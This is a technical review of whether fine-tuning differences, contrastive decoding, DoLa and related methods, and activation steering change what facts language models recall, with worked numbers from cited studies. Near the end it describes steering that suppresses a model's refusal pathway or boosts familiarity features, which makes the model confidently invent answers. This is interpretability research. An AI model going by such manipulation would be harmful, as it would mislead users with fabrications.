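That inference works only if the difference between the small models conveys how to answer questions but few of the answers themselves. Ordinary chat tuning seems to come close to this. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reduces the effect of tuning to a linear adjustment of the most probable tokens' logits, which can hold few individual facts. An adjustment learned from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model raised the 13-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on factual questions from 0.23 to 0.55. The larger model must already have been able to produce most of those correct answers.

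Other kinds of tuning do put facts into the difference between the tuned and untuned models' logits. Liu and colleagues showed this with GPT-3.5, a closed model whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. They trained a small Llama-2 model further on news articles retrieved for a set of multiple-choice questions about later events. The small model's own accuracy rose from 28.4 to 37.2 percent, still far below GPT-3.5's 54.2 percent. Adding the difference between its new and old logits to GPT-3.5's passed on information from the articles and raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 56.5 percent, or about 80 more correct answers out of roughly 3,500.

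The difference can also remove facts. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) wanted to test financial forecasts without the model recalling what happened next. They tuned one copy of a 4-billion-weight Gemma model on company takeovers that it should forget and another on takeovers that it should retain. They then added a multiple of the difference between the two copies' logits (retain minus forget) to the logits of a 27-billion-weight Gemma model. The large model became significantly less likely to name the takeovers it was meant to forget, and its MMLU score barely changed. In a separate test on news articles, the method worked even when the small models were trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. Trigram models have no conversational behaviour to pass on, so information about which words follow which was enough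 to suppress particular content.

The most direct look at the contents of a tuning difference comes from Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*. They studied models that other researchers had tuned on synthetic documents full of false facts, on subjects such as cake baking, a drug approval and Roman concrete. There were five sets of facts and four models, with between 1 and 32 billion weights. To recover the facts, Brzozowski and colleagues fed each model an almost empty prompt, such as "The" or nothing at all, and sampled from

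(1 + β) × log p(tuned) − β × log p(base),

with β = 1. A plausibility mask excluded any token that the tuned model considered less than a tenth as probable as its top choice. One language model summarised 50 such samples, and a second graded the summary from 1 to 5 against the list of implanted facts. A score of 4 requires at least two exact details, such as names or numbers. In 16 of the 20 cases the average grade was 4 or higher.

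The recovered samples even reproduced an accidental feature of the training data. The model that wrote the training documents repeatedly used a fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who appeared in 56 percent of the documents about the drug approval and in 48 percent of the recovered samples on that subject.

Brzozowski and colleagues' formula includes the tuned model in full, so successful recovery alone does not prove that the facts were in the difference. A better test is to compare the results with those at β = 0, which amounts to sampling from the tuned model alone. For the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model, amplifying the difference raised the average grade from 1.82 to 3.49. The mask exaggerates this gain, but even without it the grade rose from 3.13 to 3.96, so the difference still helped recover the implanted facts. The experiment used models of equal size and narrow tuning on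 a handful of subjects, so it shows that a difference can contain specific facts, but not how many the difference for a typical chatbot contains.

Tuning can also introduce false facts by accident. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tests whether training makes a model more likely to choose a falsehood it had produced itself, and reports an average memorisation score of 4.83 points. The Beijing example is therefore a practical risk, because a small tuned model could pass on an error that the large base model would not have made. Before attributing a gain from logit arithmetic to the large model's knowledge and the small model's behaviour, researchers need to check what the small model was tuned on, and preferably whether it can answer the test questions itself.

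### Erased or blocked

Tuning a model on one subject often lowers its scores on others, and researchers have tended to describe the lost answers as forgotten. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined these lost answers by tuning the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions, each with an explanation of the answer. The model's score on TriviaQA, which required it to generate an answer that exactly matched an accepted one, fell from 65.03 to 43.95 percent. But its accuracy on the non-medical part of MMLU, which only required choosing among options, rose slightly, from 64.82 to 65.51 percent.

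Those are different questions, so Chen and colleagues also tested the same facts in both exact-answer and multiple-choice form. Exact-answer accuracy fell from 63.1 to 43.8 percent, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The first token of the correct answer was the model's top choice almost as often as before.

They then took 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before tuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3 percent of these cases, the problem was the form or length of the reply. In one example, the model gave the correct answer first but then added an explanation, as its medical training had taught it to do, and the reply was scored as wrong. Many of the "lost" answers were therefore still present in the replies. A more forgiving score, which gives partial credit for matching words, fell by 14 points, compared with 21 under the stricter rule.

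A prompt containing four examples recovered 270 of the 300 answers, or 90 percent. Only 232 of the 300 had failed on form or length, so the prompt must have recovered at least 38 of the other 68, which included wrong names and refusals. The recovered facts had been blocked, meaning the weights still held them but tuning had made them harder to state. The remaining 30 may have been erased, or may have needed a different prompt.

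Chen and colleagues' remedy also suggests that the damage lay in how the model generated text. During medical tuning, they trained the model to keep its next-token probabilities on Wikipedia text close to those of the base model. This brought the TriviaQA score back up to 51.62 percent. Ordinary training on the same Wikipedia text lowered the score to 32.87 percent, so more exposure to encyclopaedic text did not help.

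The results for general instruction tuning are less reassuring. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked base and tuned models for the areas of 100 places, using several wordings and taking 8 to 12 samples for each question. They counted a reply as correct if the number was within 5 percent of the true figure, so long-winded phrasing should have mattered less than on TriviaQA. For Gemma-3-27b, the base model's most frequent answer was correct 88 percent of the time. The tuned model's was correct 59 percent of the time when it was prompted as a chatbot, and 58 percent when it was given the same kind of unfinished sentence that worked for the base model.

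The base model gave the correct area in at least one sample for 95 percent of the places, while the tuned model did so for only 69 percent. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model had forgotten facts. They may be right, but a dozen samples cannot distinguish a forgotten fact from one whose probability has fallen to 1 percent. Tuned models also tend to give less varied answers, which would lower the tuned model's figure even if it had lost no facts. Testing how the model ranks the correct area against wrong ones, as Chen and colleagues did for trivia, would help settle whether the facts were lost.

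Instruction tuning does not inevitably cause the loss. The share of places with at least one correct sample dropped from 82 to 77 percent for the older Gemma-2-27b and from 90 to 87 percent for Mistral-Nemo. When Khalil and Mourad ran their complete question-answering system on both versions of each model, tuning lowered the score by 0.085 points on a scale from 0 to 1 for the two Gemma-3 models, by 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and not at all for Gemma-2. A change in the average can also hide separate gains and losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts the two separately and, for Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, finds losses of 6.8 to 23.4 points and gains of 5.1 to 13.3 points on knowledge questions after instruction tuning.

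Some systems exploit the difference between tuned and untuned models by using both. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to decide, every 50 tokens, whether the base, the instruction-tuned or the fully tuned version should write the next part of a reply. The combined system scored 37.7 on PopQA, against 31.2 for the best single version, and across their tests the selector used the base model most often for recalling knowledge. In one example, all three versions failed to name the place in the West Bank associated with the temptation of Christ, but the combined system correctly named the Mount of Temptation. The name probably came from the pretraining that all three versions share, but the selector added some outside information about which version to trust, because it had learned from thousands of scored examples.

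Decoding could therefore help a tuned model recover answers that tuning blocked. This would move the model back towards what its base version could already say, and would exceed the limits of pretraining only if the base model had also failed to state those facts. If the base model is available, using it directly may be simpler. Khalil and Mourad gave the base version of Gemma-3-27b a few completed examples, sampled 64 to 256 continuations per question and kept only the answers that recurred. This system scored 0.684 in a competition that barred search and further training, while their best system built on the tuned version scored 0.568.

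## How does contrastive decoding change which answer comes out?

Contrastive decoding favours tokens that a strong model scores higher than a weak one does. The arithmetic is similar to that of emulated fine-tuning, which adds the change that tuning made in a small model to a large one, but the two models in contrastive decoding usually differ in size instead of tuning. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method to make long passages less repetitive and more coherent. Small models produce more repetitive and off-topic text than large ones do, so subtracting a small model's scores should reduce both problems in a large model's text. It should also favour facts that only the large model has learned.

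In one example from the contrastive decoding paper, the text has just mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the strong model gives much of its probability to repeating those names. It gives the correct continuation, 1961, only 10 percent. Contrastive decoding strongly favours 1961 because the weak model gives it a much lower probability.

### The formula and the mask

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the score of a token w as

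score(w) = (1 + β) × s_strong(w) − β × s_weak(w),

where s_strong and s_weak are the two models' logits and β sets the strength of the contrast. In terms of probabilities,

p(w) ∝ p_strong(w) × [p_strong(w) / p_weak(w)]^β.

At β = 0 the weak model has no effect. As β grows, the ratio in brackets matters more, and in the limit it alone determines the ranking, as in the original rule. O'Brien and Lewis mostly set β to 0.5 and pair a model of 65 billion weights with one of 1.5 billion. Results on arithmetic problems were worse with a weak model of 7 billion weights, probably because it shared too many of the larger model's abilities.

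The ratio can be too high for implausible tokens. In the Honolulu passage, Li and colleagues' strong model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the weak model gave it 8 in 100 trillion. "NetMessage" therefore had by far the higher ratio and would have been chosen over "1961". The ratio can also be too low for tokens that are easy to predict. After the fragment "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99 percent, so its ratio is close to 1 and almost any other token could have a higher one.

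A plausibility mask deals with both. It keeps a token only if

p_strong(w) ≥ α × (probability of the strong model's top token),

and Li and colleagues set α to 0.1. "NetMessage" falls far below the threshold, while "orn" is the only token above it. In general, no second token can pass once the top token's probability exceeds 1/(1 + α), or about 91 percent for α = 0.1. The contrast therefore can't change a token about which the strong model is very confident, even if that token is wrong.

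### DoLa, step by step

DoLa, the method of Chuang and colleagues, needs only one model. Its strong predictor is the model's final layer and its weak predictor is an earlier layer. For each new token, it works as follows:

1. Run the text through the network and keep the vector that each layer produces at the last position.
2. Apply the vocabulary head and the softmax to the vectors from a set of early layers, as if the network ended there. Each of these layers now has its own next-token probabilities.
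3. Measure how much each early layer's probabilities, Q, differ from the final layer's, P, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q. Choose the early layer with the largest divergence.
4. Subtract each token's log-probability in that layer from its log-probability in the final layer.
5. Discard the tokens that fail the mask, with the final layer as the strong predictor, and apply the softmax to the rest.

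Contrastive decoding made generation 1 to 8 percent slower in Chuang and colleagues' tests. They divided each model's layers into two to four groups and used labelled examples to choose which group to search. That choice adds at most two bits of outside information.

Comparing layers might help because facts seem to enter the prediction late. Chuang and colleagues asked a 32-layer model to name the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize and the year of the award. Its predictions for words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, had settled by the middle layers, but its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few. A layer just before such a change might hold plausible but less factual candidates, so subtracting its scores would emphasize what the later layers added.

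### The capital of Washington State

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the method with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, although Seattle is much better known. The probabilities here are illustrative, not measurements:

| Token | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Olympia | 0.35 | 0.05 | 7 |
| Tacoma | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 |

Greedy decoding outputs "Seattle". DoLa scores each answer by the ratio of its probability in the later layer to its probability in the earlier one. Seattle's ratio is 1 because its probability has not risen between the two layers, while Olympia's is 7. If these are the only two candidates, DoLa gives Olympia 87.5 percent.

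Adding Tacoma makes DoLa choose the wrong answer. The mask's threshold is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, so Tacoma passes with a probability of 0.05. Its ratio of 50 is higher than Olympia's 7, and DoLa gives it a probability of 86 percent. Tacoma is seven times less likely than Olympia in the final layer, but the ratio measures only how much each probability rose from the earlier layer.

A weaker contrast would have produced the right answer, Olympia. With β = 0.5, O'Brien and Lewis's formula gives the three cities scores of 0.45, 0.93 and 0.35, and Olympia scores highest for any β between about 0.13 and 0.99. Another question might have a different range or none, and finding a good β requires questions with known answers.

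The mask can also remove the right answer. If the final layer had given Olympia a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.35, Olympia would have missed the threshold, however steeply its probability had risen. Reducing α to 0.05 would lower the threshold to 0.0225 and keep Olympia, along with any wrong city whose probability was between the two thresholds.

DoLa can change a correct answer into a wrong one even when the model already ranks the correct answer first. Suppose the question is about the state's largest city, Seattle, and the final layer gives Seattle 0.60 and Olympia 0.20. If the early layer's probabilities are the same as before, the ratio is 1.3 for Seattle and 4 for Olympia, so DoLa picks Olympia.

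The rule can therefore reorder candidates that are already plausible at the final layer, but this improves the order only if answers whose scores rise tend to be true. Sometimes they are, as when Chuang and colleagues asked a 33-billion-weight Llama model for the date the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. Ordinary decoding gave 4 July 1776, and DoLa gave the correct date, 2 August. But a misconception's score also rises if the later layers reinforce it, and Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation acquired in training.

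Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, checked the assumption by following the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers of several models. Both probabilities stayed near zero and then rose sharply at the same layer. If Seattle and Olympia both start at 0.001, their ratios are 450 and 350, and Seattle stays ahead. If Olympia starts at 0.0007 instead, its ratio is 500 and it wins, but only because of a difference of 0.0003 in the starting probabilities. Differences that small are unlikely to be a reliable sign of truth.

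There are also errors that no reordering of plausible tokens can fix. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, examined wrong answers whose tokens Mistral-7B gave an average probability of at least 95 percent. In more than a third of them, the correct answer's first token ranked below 50th.

### Could the contrast imitate a larger model?

The best argument that contrastive decoding can do more comes from Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*. They interpret the contrast as a forecast of what a much larger model would predict. The formula can be rewritten as

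score(w) = s_strong(w) + β × [s_strong(w) − s_weak(w)],

so it starts from the strong model and continues in the direction that led there from the weak one. Suppose that a token's logit changes by the same amount every time the model's size is multiplied by a given factor. The score is then exactly the logit of a hypothetical model of size

N_strong × (N_strong / N_weak)^β.

Chang and colleagues prove this in slightly different notation. Their main experiments used two Pythia models, a strong one with 6.9 billion weights and a weak one with 70 million, a ratio of about 99. The hypothetical model would have about 69 billion weights at β = 0.5 and 680 billion at β = 1.

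Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer's logit rises from 2 in the weak model to 5 in the strong one, while a popular mistake's logit rises from 4 to 5.5. The strong model still scores the mistake higher. At β = 0.5, contrastive decoding scores the right answer 6.5 and the mistake 6.25, so it picks the right answer, which greedy decoding would have produced only with a bigger model. In that sense, contrastive decoding would make the strong model more factual than its own pretraining allows.

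The extra information comes from the weak model, because comparing it with the strong model reveals a trend that neither shows alone. If a fact has left no trace in either model, there is no trend to extrapolate, only noise. The same might be true of a fact that models learn only above a certain size, if both models are smaller than that.

The forecast should also fail when the trend from the weak model to the strong one isn't linear, since an easy answer's probability may already have reached its maximum in the weak model. Chang and colleagues call this failure "obvious blindness". In their example, a question about flying animals includes clues that point to bees, and both models give "Bees" a high score. Only the strong model also gives "Invertebrates" an appreciable score, so the contrast ranks this rarer, less accurate answer first. The small model correctly predicts every word in the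 phrase "President of the United States Joe Biden", and a full-strength contrast without a mask gives each of those words a probability near zero.

Contrastive decoding can also fail when the two models have different training data. If the weak model's data mentioned Biden more often than Trump and the strong model's did not, subtracting the weak model would push the output towards Trump, even in a sentence about who was president from 2021 to 2024. The difference between the models would then reflect their training data as well as their sizes, so both models should come from the same family.

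### Tests of the extrapolation

To deal with easy answers, Chang and colleagues replaced the straight line with a curve that levels off. For a token whose probability falls as models grow, they assume

p(s) = p∞ + a × exp(−max(0, b(s − d))),

where s is the logarithm of the model's size, p∞ is the probability in an infinitely large model, and a, b and d determine the shape of the curve. They flip rising probabilities before fitting and flip them back afterwards. Medium-sized models supply extra points on the curve, seven sizes in all for Pythia. Running every model for each new token would be too slow, so they train the small model until subtracting its logits from the large model's gives approximately p∞.

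This method, called asymptotic probability decoding, involves training but leaves the strong model's weights unchanged. The training text was a million lines of Wikipedia, about 1.6 percent of the total. The targets were the models' own probabilities instead of the actual next words, so the method probably gained little from the facts in those lines.

In one test, models continued sentences from Wikipedia, and the study measured the share of named people, places and things in their continuations that did not appear on the relevant Wikipedia pages. With similar sampling settings, this share fell from 40.9 percent under contrastive decoding to 40.0 percent under the new method for Pythia, and from 36.0 to 32.3 percent for OPT. The measure is imperfect because a name missing from those pages may still be correct. In a human evaluation of 150 continuations, raters gave the new method 2.07 out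 of 5 for factuality and contrastive decoding 2.00. With a different sampling rule, the scores were 2.31 and 2.16. The raters often disagreed, so neither difference is strong evidence.

The question-answering tests are closer to the dispute over recall. Chang and colleagues mainly used commonsense questions, but they also took questions from SQuAD, a reading test, and removed the passages that contained the answers. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability:

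| Strong model | Ordinary probabilities | Contrastive decoding | Asymptotic decoding | Next larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9B | 5.43 | 5.03 | 5.02 | 4.98 (12B) |
| OPT, 6.7B | 5.65 | 5.40 | 5.44 | 5.27 (13B) |
| Qwen1.5, 4B | 5.04 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 3.24 (7B) |

For Pythia, the contrast improved results almost as much as using a model with nearly twice as many weights. A perplexity of 5.43 corresponds to a typical probability of 18.4 percent for each token of the right answer, and 5.03 to 19.9 percent. For Qwen, both methods slightly lowered these probabilities, while the real 7-billion-weight model did far better. Chang and colleagues suggest that the weak Qwen model, at half a billion weights, was too close in size to the strong one. Results on the commonsense questions were also mixed. Asymptotic decoding usually beat the contrast for Pythia and sometimes beat the 12-billion-weight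 model, but its results for OPT were inconsistent.

The test conditions favoured both methods. Chang and colleagues reported results at the best contrast strength for each dataset, which they chose on the same questions. More importantly, they removed every question whose correct answer was not among the strong model's top 20 candidates. They had a good technical reason, since they trained the small model mostly on the top 20, but the experiment therefore tested only whether extrapolation improves the ranking of answers already near the top. The results are decent evidence that the trend between two models sometimes points towards the truth, but they don't show whether extrapolation can recover answers that the strong model ranks 50th. Matching a 12-billion-weight model also falls far short of matching the 680-billion-weight model that the formula predicts at β = 1.

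### Building a better weak predictor

The same reasoning applies to layers. DoLa can be read as an estimate of what the model would predict if it had more layers. Wang and colleagues describe a later method that explicitly extrapolates token probabilities beyond the last layer. Most other variants keep the subtraction but change the weak predictor.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) changes how DoLa chooses its early layer. It uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each position draws on earlier tokens, instead of comparing vocabulary probabilities. Its results on two multiple-choice tests matched or beat DoLa's.

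A better way of choosing a layer can help only if some early layer has a useful prediction to subtract. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the layers DoLa chooses often don't have one. The study gave 1,000 trivia questions to the tuned 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1 model and measured the entropy of its predictions, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. The final layer's average was 1.37, about what an even split among four tokens would give. The early layer's average was 11.75, and the maximum for Llama-3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76, so the early layer gave nearly every token the same probability. On average, the early layer's 25 most probable tokens included 0.43 of the final layer's top 25.

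If the early layer's prediction is flat, meaning every token has the same probability, step 4 subtracts the same number from every score, and the softmax returns the final layer's probabilities unchanged, apart from the tokens removed by the mask. In the capital example, Seattle would stay ahead of Olympia. DoLa's selection rule makes it more likely that a flat layer is chosen, because a flat prediction has a large Jensen–Shannon divergence from a confident one. Yu and colleagues report that the rule often picked the earliest layer available.

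PruneCD, their alternative, skips several layers in the middle of the network but still runs the last ones, which sharpen the prediction. To decide which layers to skip, Yu and colleagues removed one layer at a time and tested the damaged model on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. They then skipped the layers whose removal had lowered the score most. Testing every set of four layers out of 32 would have taken 35,960 trials, whereas this shortcut takes 32 at most. The full and damaged models run side by side, and the final score is

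log p_full(w) − λ × log p_damaged(w),

with the usual mask, where λ sets the strength of the contrast. The damaged model's entropy was 2.27, and its top 25 tokens included 15.5 of the full model's. It therefore made definite predictions about many of the same candidates, which gave the subtraction something to work on.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LayerCake*, also damage the model deliberately, but by blocking attention rather than removing layers. In a 32-layer Llama-2 model, they found that the first five layers attend mostly to punctuation and the marker at the start of the text, while the next dozen shift towards words that carry meaning. Blocking attention to each kind of token in the corresponding layers changed the answer to "What is the most popular sport in Japan?" from baseball to sumo. Subtracting the damaged model's scores then penalises sumo. Wu and colleagues want the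 damaged model's mistakes to be relevant to the question, since random mistakes would penalise tokens that the model would not have chosen anyway.

Both methods replace DoLa's assumption with the assumption that damage lowers the scores of true answers more than those of false ones. But damage may lower a misconception's score just as much, and a well-known fact may be penalized because it still scores high in the damaged model. A sharper weak predictor has improved ordinary recall only slightly. On the same Llama-3.1 model, PruneCD raised the share of exactly correct answers from 67.0 to 67.5 percent on TriviaQA and from 37.0 to 37.6 percent on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

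## What can steering a model's internal activations change?

Contrastive decoding adjusts a model's scores after the network has calculated them, so it can do little when the right answer ranks very low. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations partway through the network, and the remaining layers use the altered activations. In principle, this could change which facts the model retrieves, but that depends on how retrieval works.

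### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer has two main parts, attention and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention works through several parallel units called heads, while the MLP processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the vector at each position.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right continuation is "Apple". They blocked parts of the calculation, measured what happened to the prediction, and identified three steps:

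1. The early layers, mainly their MLPs, gather attributes of the subject at its last token. The vector at the end of "Iron Man", for example, comes to encode "Marvel", "comics", "armor" and "Stark".
2. Information about the relation, such as ownership, moves to the last position in the sentence.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position use the relation to select the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

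Switching off early MLPs in GPT-2 left about 88 percent fewer subject-related words among the 50 that the subject's vector favoured most. Switching off attention in the same layers reduced the number by less than 30 percent. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent.

The third step, extraction by attention, is a large part of recalling a fact. When attention extracted the right attribute, that attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector and first in the attention output. The model therefore has to do much more than gather a fact about the subject in order to state it.

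The roles of attention and MLPs vary between models. In GPT-2, the top token in attention's output matched the final answer in at least one layer for 68 percent of the queries, so the model probably retrieved some answers another way. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that models based on Qwen's architecture store factual associations more in attention than in MLPs. Geva and colleagues studied only queries that the models answered correctly, so their results don't show what goes wrong when models answer incorrectly.

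### Which errors could steering repair?

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied the same account to wrong answers. They gave three models fill-in-the-blank queries and converted each MLP's output at the subject's last token into vocabulary scores. If the right answer ranked in the top 1 percent of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved it but failed to select it. Otherwise, they classed the error as a missing attribute.

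| Model | Correct answers (percent) | Errors from a missing attribute (percent) | Errors of selection (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B, tuned | 49.7 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 24.8 | 30.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 26.6 | 67.3 | 32.7 |

Steering is better suited to errors of selection than to missing attributes, because later heads can't select an attribute that isn't there. Errors of selection also seem easier to disturb. Adding random noise to the subject's embedding made the models prefer the right answer to their original wrong one about 55 percent of the time for errors of selection, against 14 percent for missing attributes. Even then, the models might still have given a different wrong answer.

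The table probably overstates how many errors steering could fix. An answer passes the test if it ranks in the top 1 percent of Llama-2's vocabulary, or 320 tokens, in any of 32 layers. If its rank were random and independent in each layer, it would pass 28 percent of the time. Real layers are not independent, but passing is still weaker evidence of a stored fact than completing the original sentence, the test that Calderon and colleagues use. Yu and colleagues did not try steering either. To fix the errors, they trained the models on the right answers, which changes the weights and supplies the missing facts.

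There is a further difficulty, because most steering methods add the same vector whatever the question. Suppose they add a vector v to the final activation x. Each token w has its own vector u(w) in the vocabulary head, and its logit is u(w) · x, so steering changes it to

u(w) · (x + v) = u(w) · x + u(w) · v.

The last term does not depend on the question, apart from a rescaling step that many models apply first. A vector that lifts "Olympia" above "Seattle" for the capital of Washington State would give "Olympia" the same boost when the question is about California. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the later layers combine it with the question, so its effect can vary. But one vector can correct many unrelated facts only if the network already computes some general signal of truth and the later layers use that signal to select an answer.

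### Inference-time intervention

The best-known attempt to exploit such a signal comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Their method has five steps:

1. Take the questions in TruthfulQA, each with several true and false answers, which makes 5,918 labelled pairs of a question and an answer.
2. Run each pair through the model and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
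3. For each head, train a probe to tell true answers from false ones, and rank the heads by the probe's accuracy on pairs left out of its training.
4. Keep the best K heads. For each one, compute the direction θ from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, and the standard deviation σ of its outputs along that direction.
5. While the model generates a reply, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head at every new token, where α sets the strength.

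In LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, probes on many attention heads did no better than chance at judging whether an answer was true, but the best probe was right 83.3 percent of the time. Li and colleagues found that probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, which they took as a sign that the model contains information missing from its answers. The comparison favors the probe, because judging a proposed answer is easier than producing one, and random guessing gets half of the judgements right.

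The main experiments used 48 attention heads and a strength of 15. Because the shift never varies, a developer can build it into the model as one constant vector per layer. This adds almost no computation, but the vectors can hold little information about individual facts.

The results on TruthfulQA were large for their time. Alpaca and Vicuna are tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, and each cell gives the percentage before and after steering:

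| Model | Truthful replies | Truthful and informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 45.1 | 30.5 → 42.3 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

The direction mattered, since steering in random directions raised the share of LLaMA's replies that were truthful to only 32.3 percent. But steering improved written replies by 13 to 34 points and multiple-choice answers by only 3 to 6. If it had made the model much better at distinguishing truth from misconception, multiple-choice answers should have improved more.

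Refusals account for part of the difference, since they count as truthful and stronger steering produced more replies of "I have no comment". Judging by its figures, Vicuna's share of informative replies fell from about 93 to 84 percent. Alpaca's stayed near 98 percent, so refusals cannot explain its gain. Steering may have made Alpaca avoid the popular mistakes that TruthfulQA invites, a tendency that the steering direction could have picked up from the labelled answers. *IDEEA* (2026) reports a worse case on Llama2 7B, where the method raised the truthfulness score but refusals climbed to 31 percent of all answers. It proposes choosing among several directions to suit each input, since a single average direction can push every answer towards the same refusal.

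Putting examples in the prompt worked at least as well as steering. When both methods could use only 5 percent of the questions, LLaMA's answers were truthful 49.1 percent of the time with steering and 49.5 percent with examples. They were both truthful and informative 43.5 percent of the time with steering and 49.5 percent with examples.

Outside TruthfulQA the effects were smaller. The same directions raised accuracy from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU. None of these tests required the model to generate an answer. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, it only had to give the right answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4, so guessing would score 50 percent. The gains are some evidence that the directions carry over to other questions, but they measure how well the model ranks the answers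 it is given, not how well it recalls answers on its own.

### Choosing better heads

The method's effect also depends heavily on the model. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-7B and found that it made the model worse. They suspect the cause is a newer form of attention in which several heads share part of their calculation. To fix this, they choose the heads differently, because a linear probe can miss a signal that is mixed with others.

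For each head, the method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the head's output into a short sequence of codes and then reconstructs it. The training also pushes the codes for true and false answers apart. Two small models then learn which sequences of codes go with true answers and which with false ones. The head's score measures how well their predictions separate true from false answers on held-out examples. The steering hardly changes. It still adds an average difference to 48 heads, but heads with higher scores get a stronger push.

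| Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA (percent) | No steering | Inference-time intervention | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, multiple choice | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Tuned model, multiple choice | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |
| Tuned model, truthful replies | 76.1 | 57.5 | 80.6 |
| Tuned model, informative replies | 22.7 | 25.8 | 39.8 |

REAL added 4.2 points compared with no steering, or about 17 more correct choices on a test set of 409 questions. The improvement of up to 81.5 percent that Zhan and colleagues advertise is relative to the older method on the tuned model, where the older method had done serious damage.

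Truthful and informative replies both became more common, so REAL did not simply make the model refuse more often. However, GPT-5-mini, the judge, rated fewer than a quarter of the unsteered model's replies as informative, which suggests an unusually strict standard. The training and test questions also both came from TruthfulQA, so the modest gain could reflect either better recall or better recognition of the kinds of misconceptions common in that benchmark.

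### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Steering has a clearer effect on whether a model answers at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises the subject of a question. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept.

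They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature responds to *12 Angry Men* and another to the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

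Raising the unknown-entity feature made the tuned 2-billion-weight model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when this feature was raised.

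The features seem to act on the third step of recall. Raising the unknown-entity feature made later heads attend less to the name, even for known entities, and raising the known-entity feature made them attend more. Attending more to "Wilson Brown" does not help if the early layers have gathered no information about him.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude. In one experiment, recounted in Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie*, researchers asked Claude about a fictional person, Michael Batkin, while stimulating its features for known entities and suppressing its refusal pathway. Claude confidently invented an answer. On this account, the model declines to answer by default but stops declining when it recognises a name, so some hallucinations occur when it recognises the name but has not stored the fact requested.

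A feature for familiarity carries almost none of the content of a fact. Turning it up pushes later layers toward answering but doesn't supply the missing information, such as a date of birth. This mostly converts abstentions into wrong answers, while turning up its counterpart converts both right and wrong answers into abstentions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a dictionary of 32,768 features. One feature promoted the opening word of a refusal, but no comparable feature marked wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topics and phrasing. A model may therefore have a feature that controls refusal without having one that controls accuracy.

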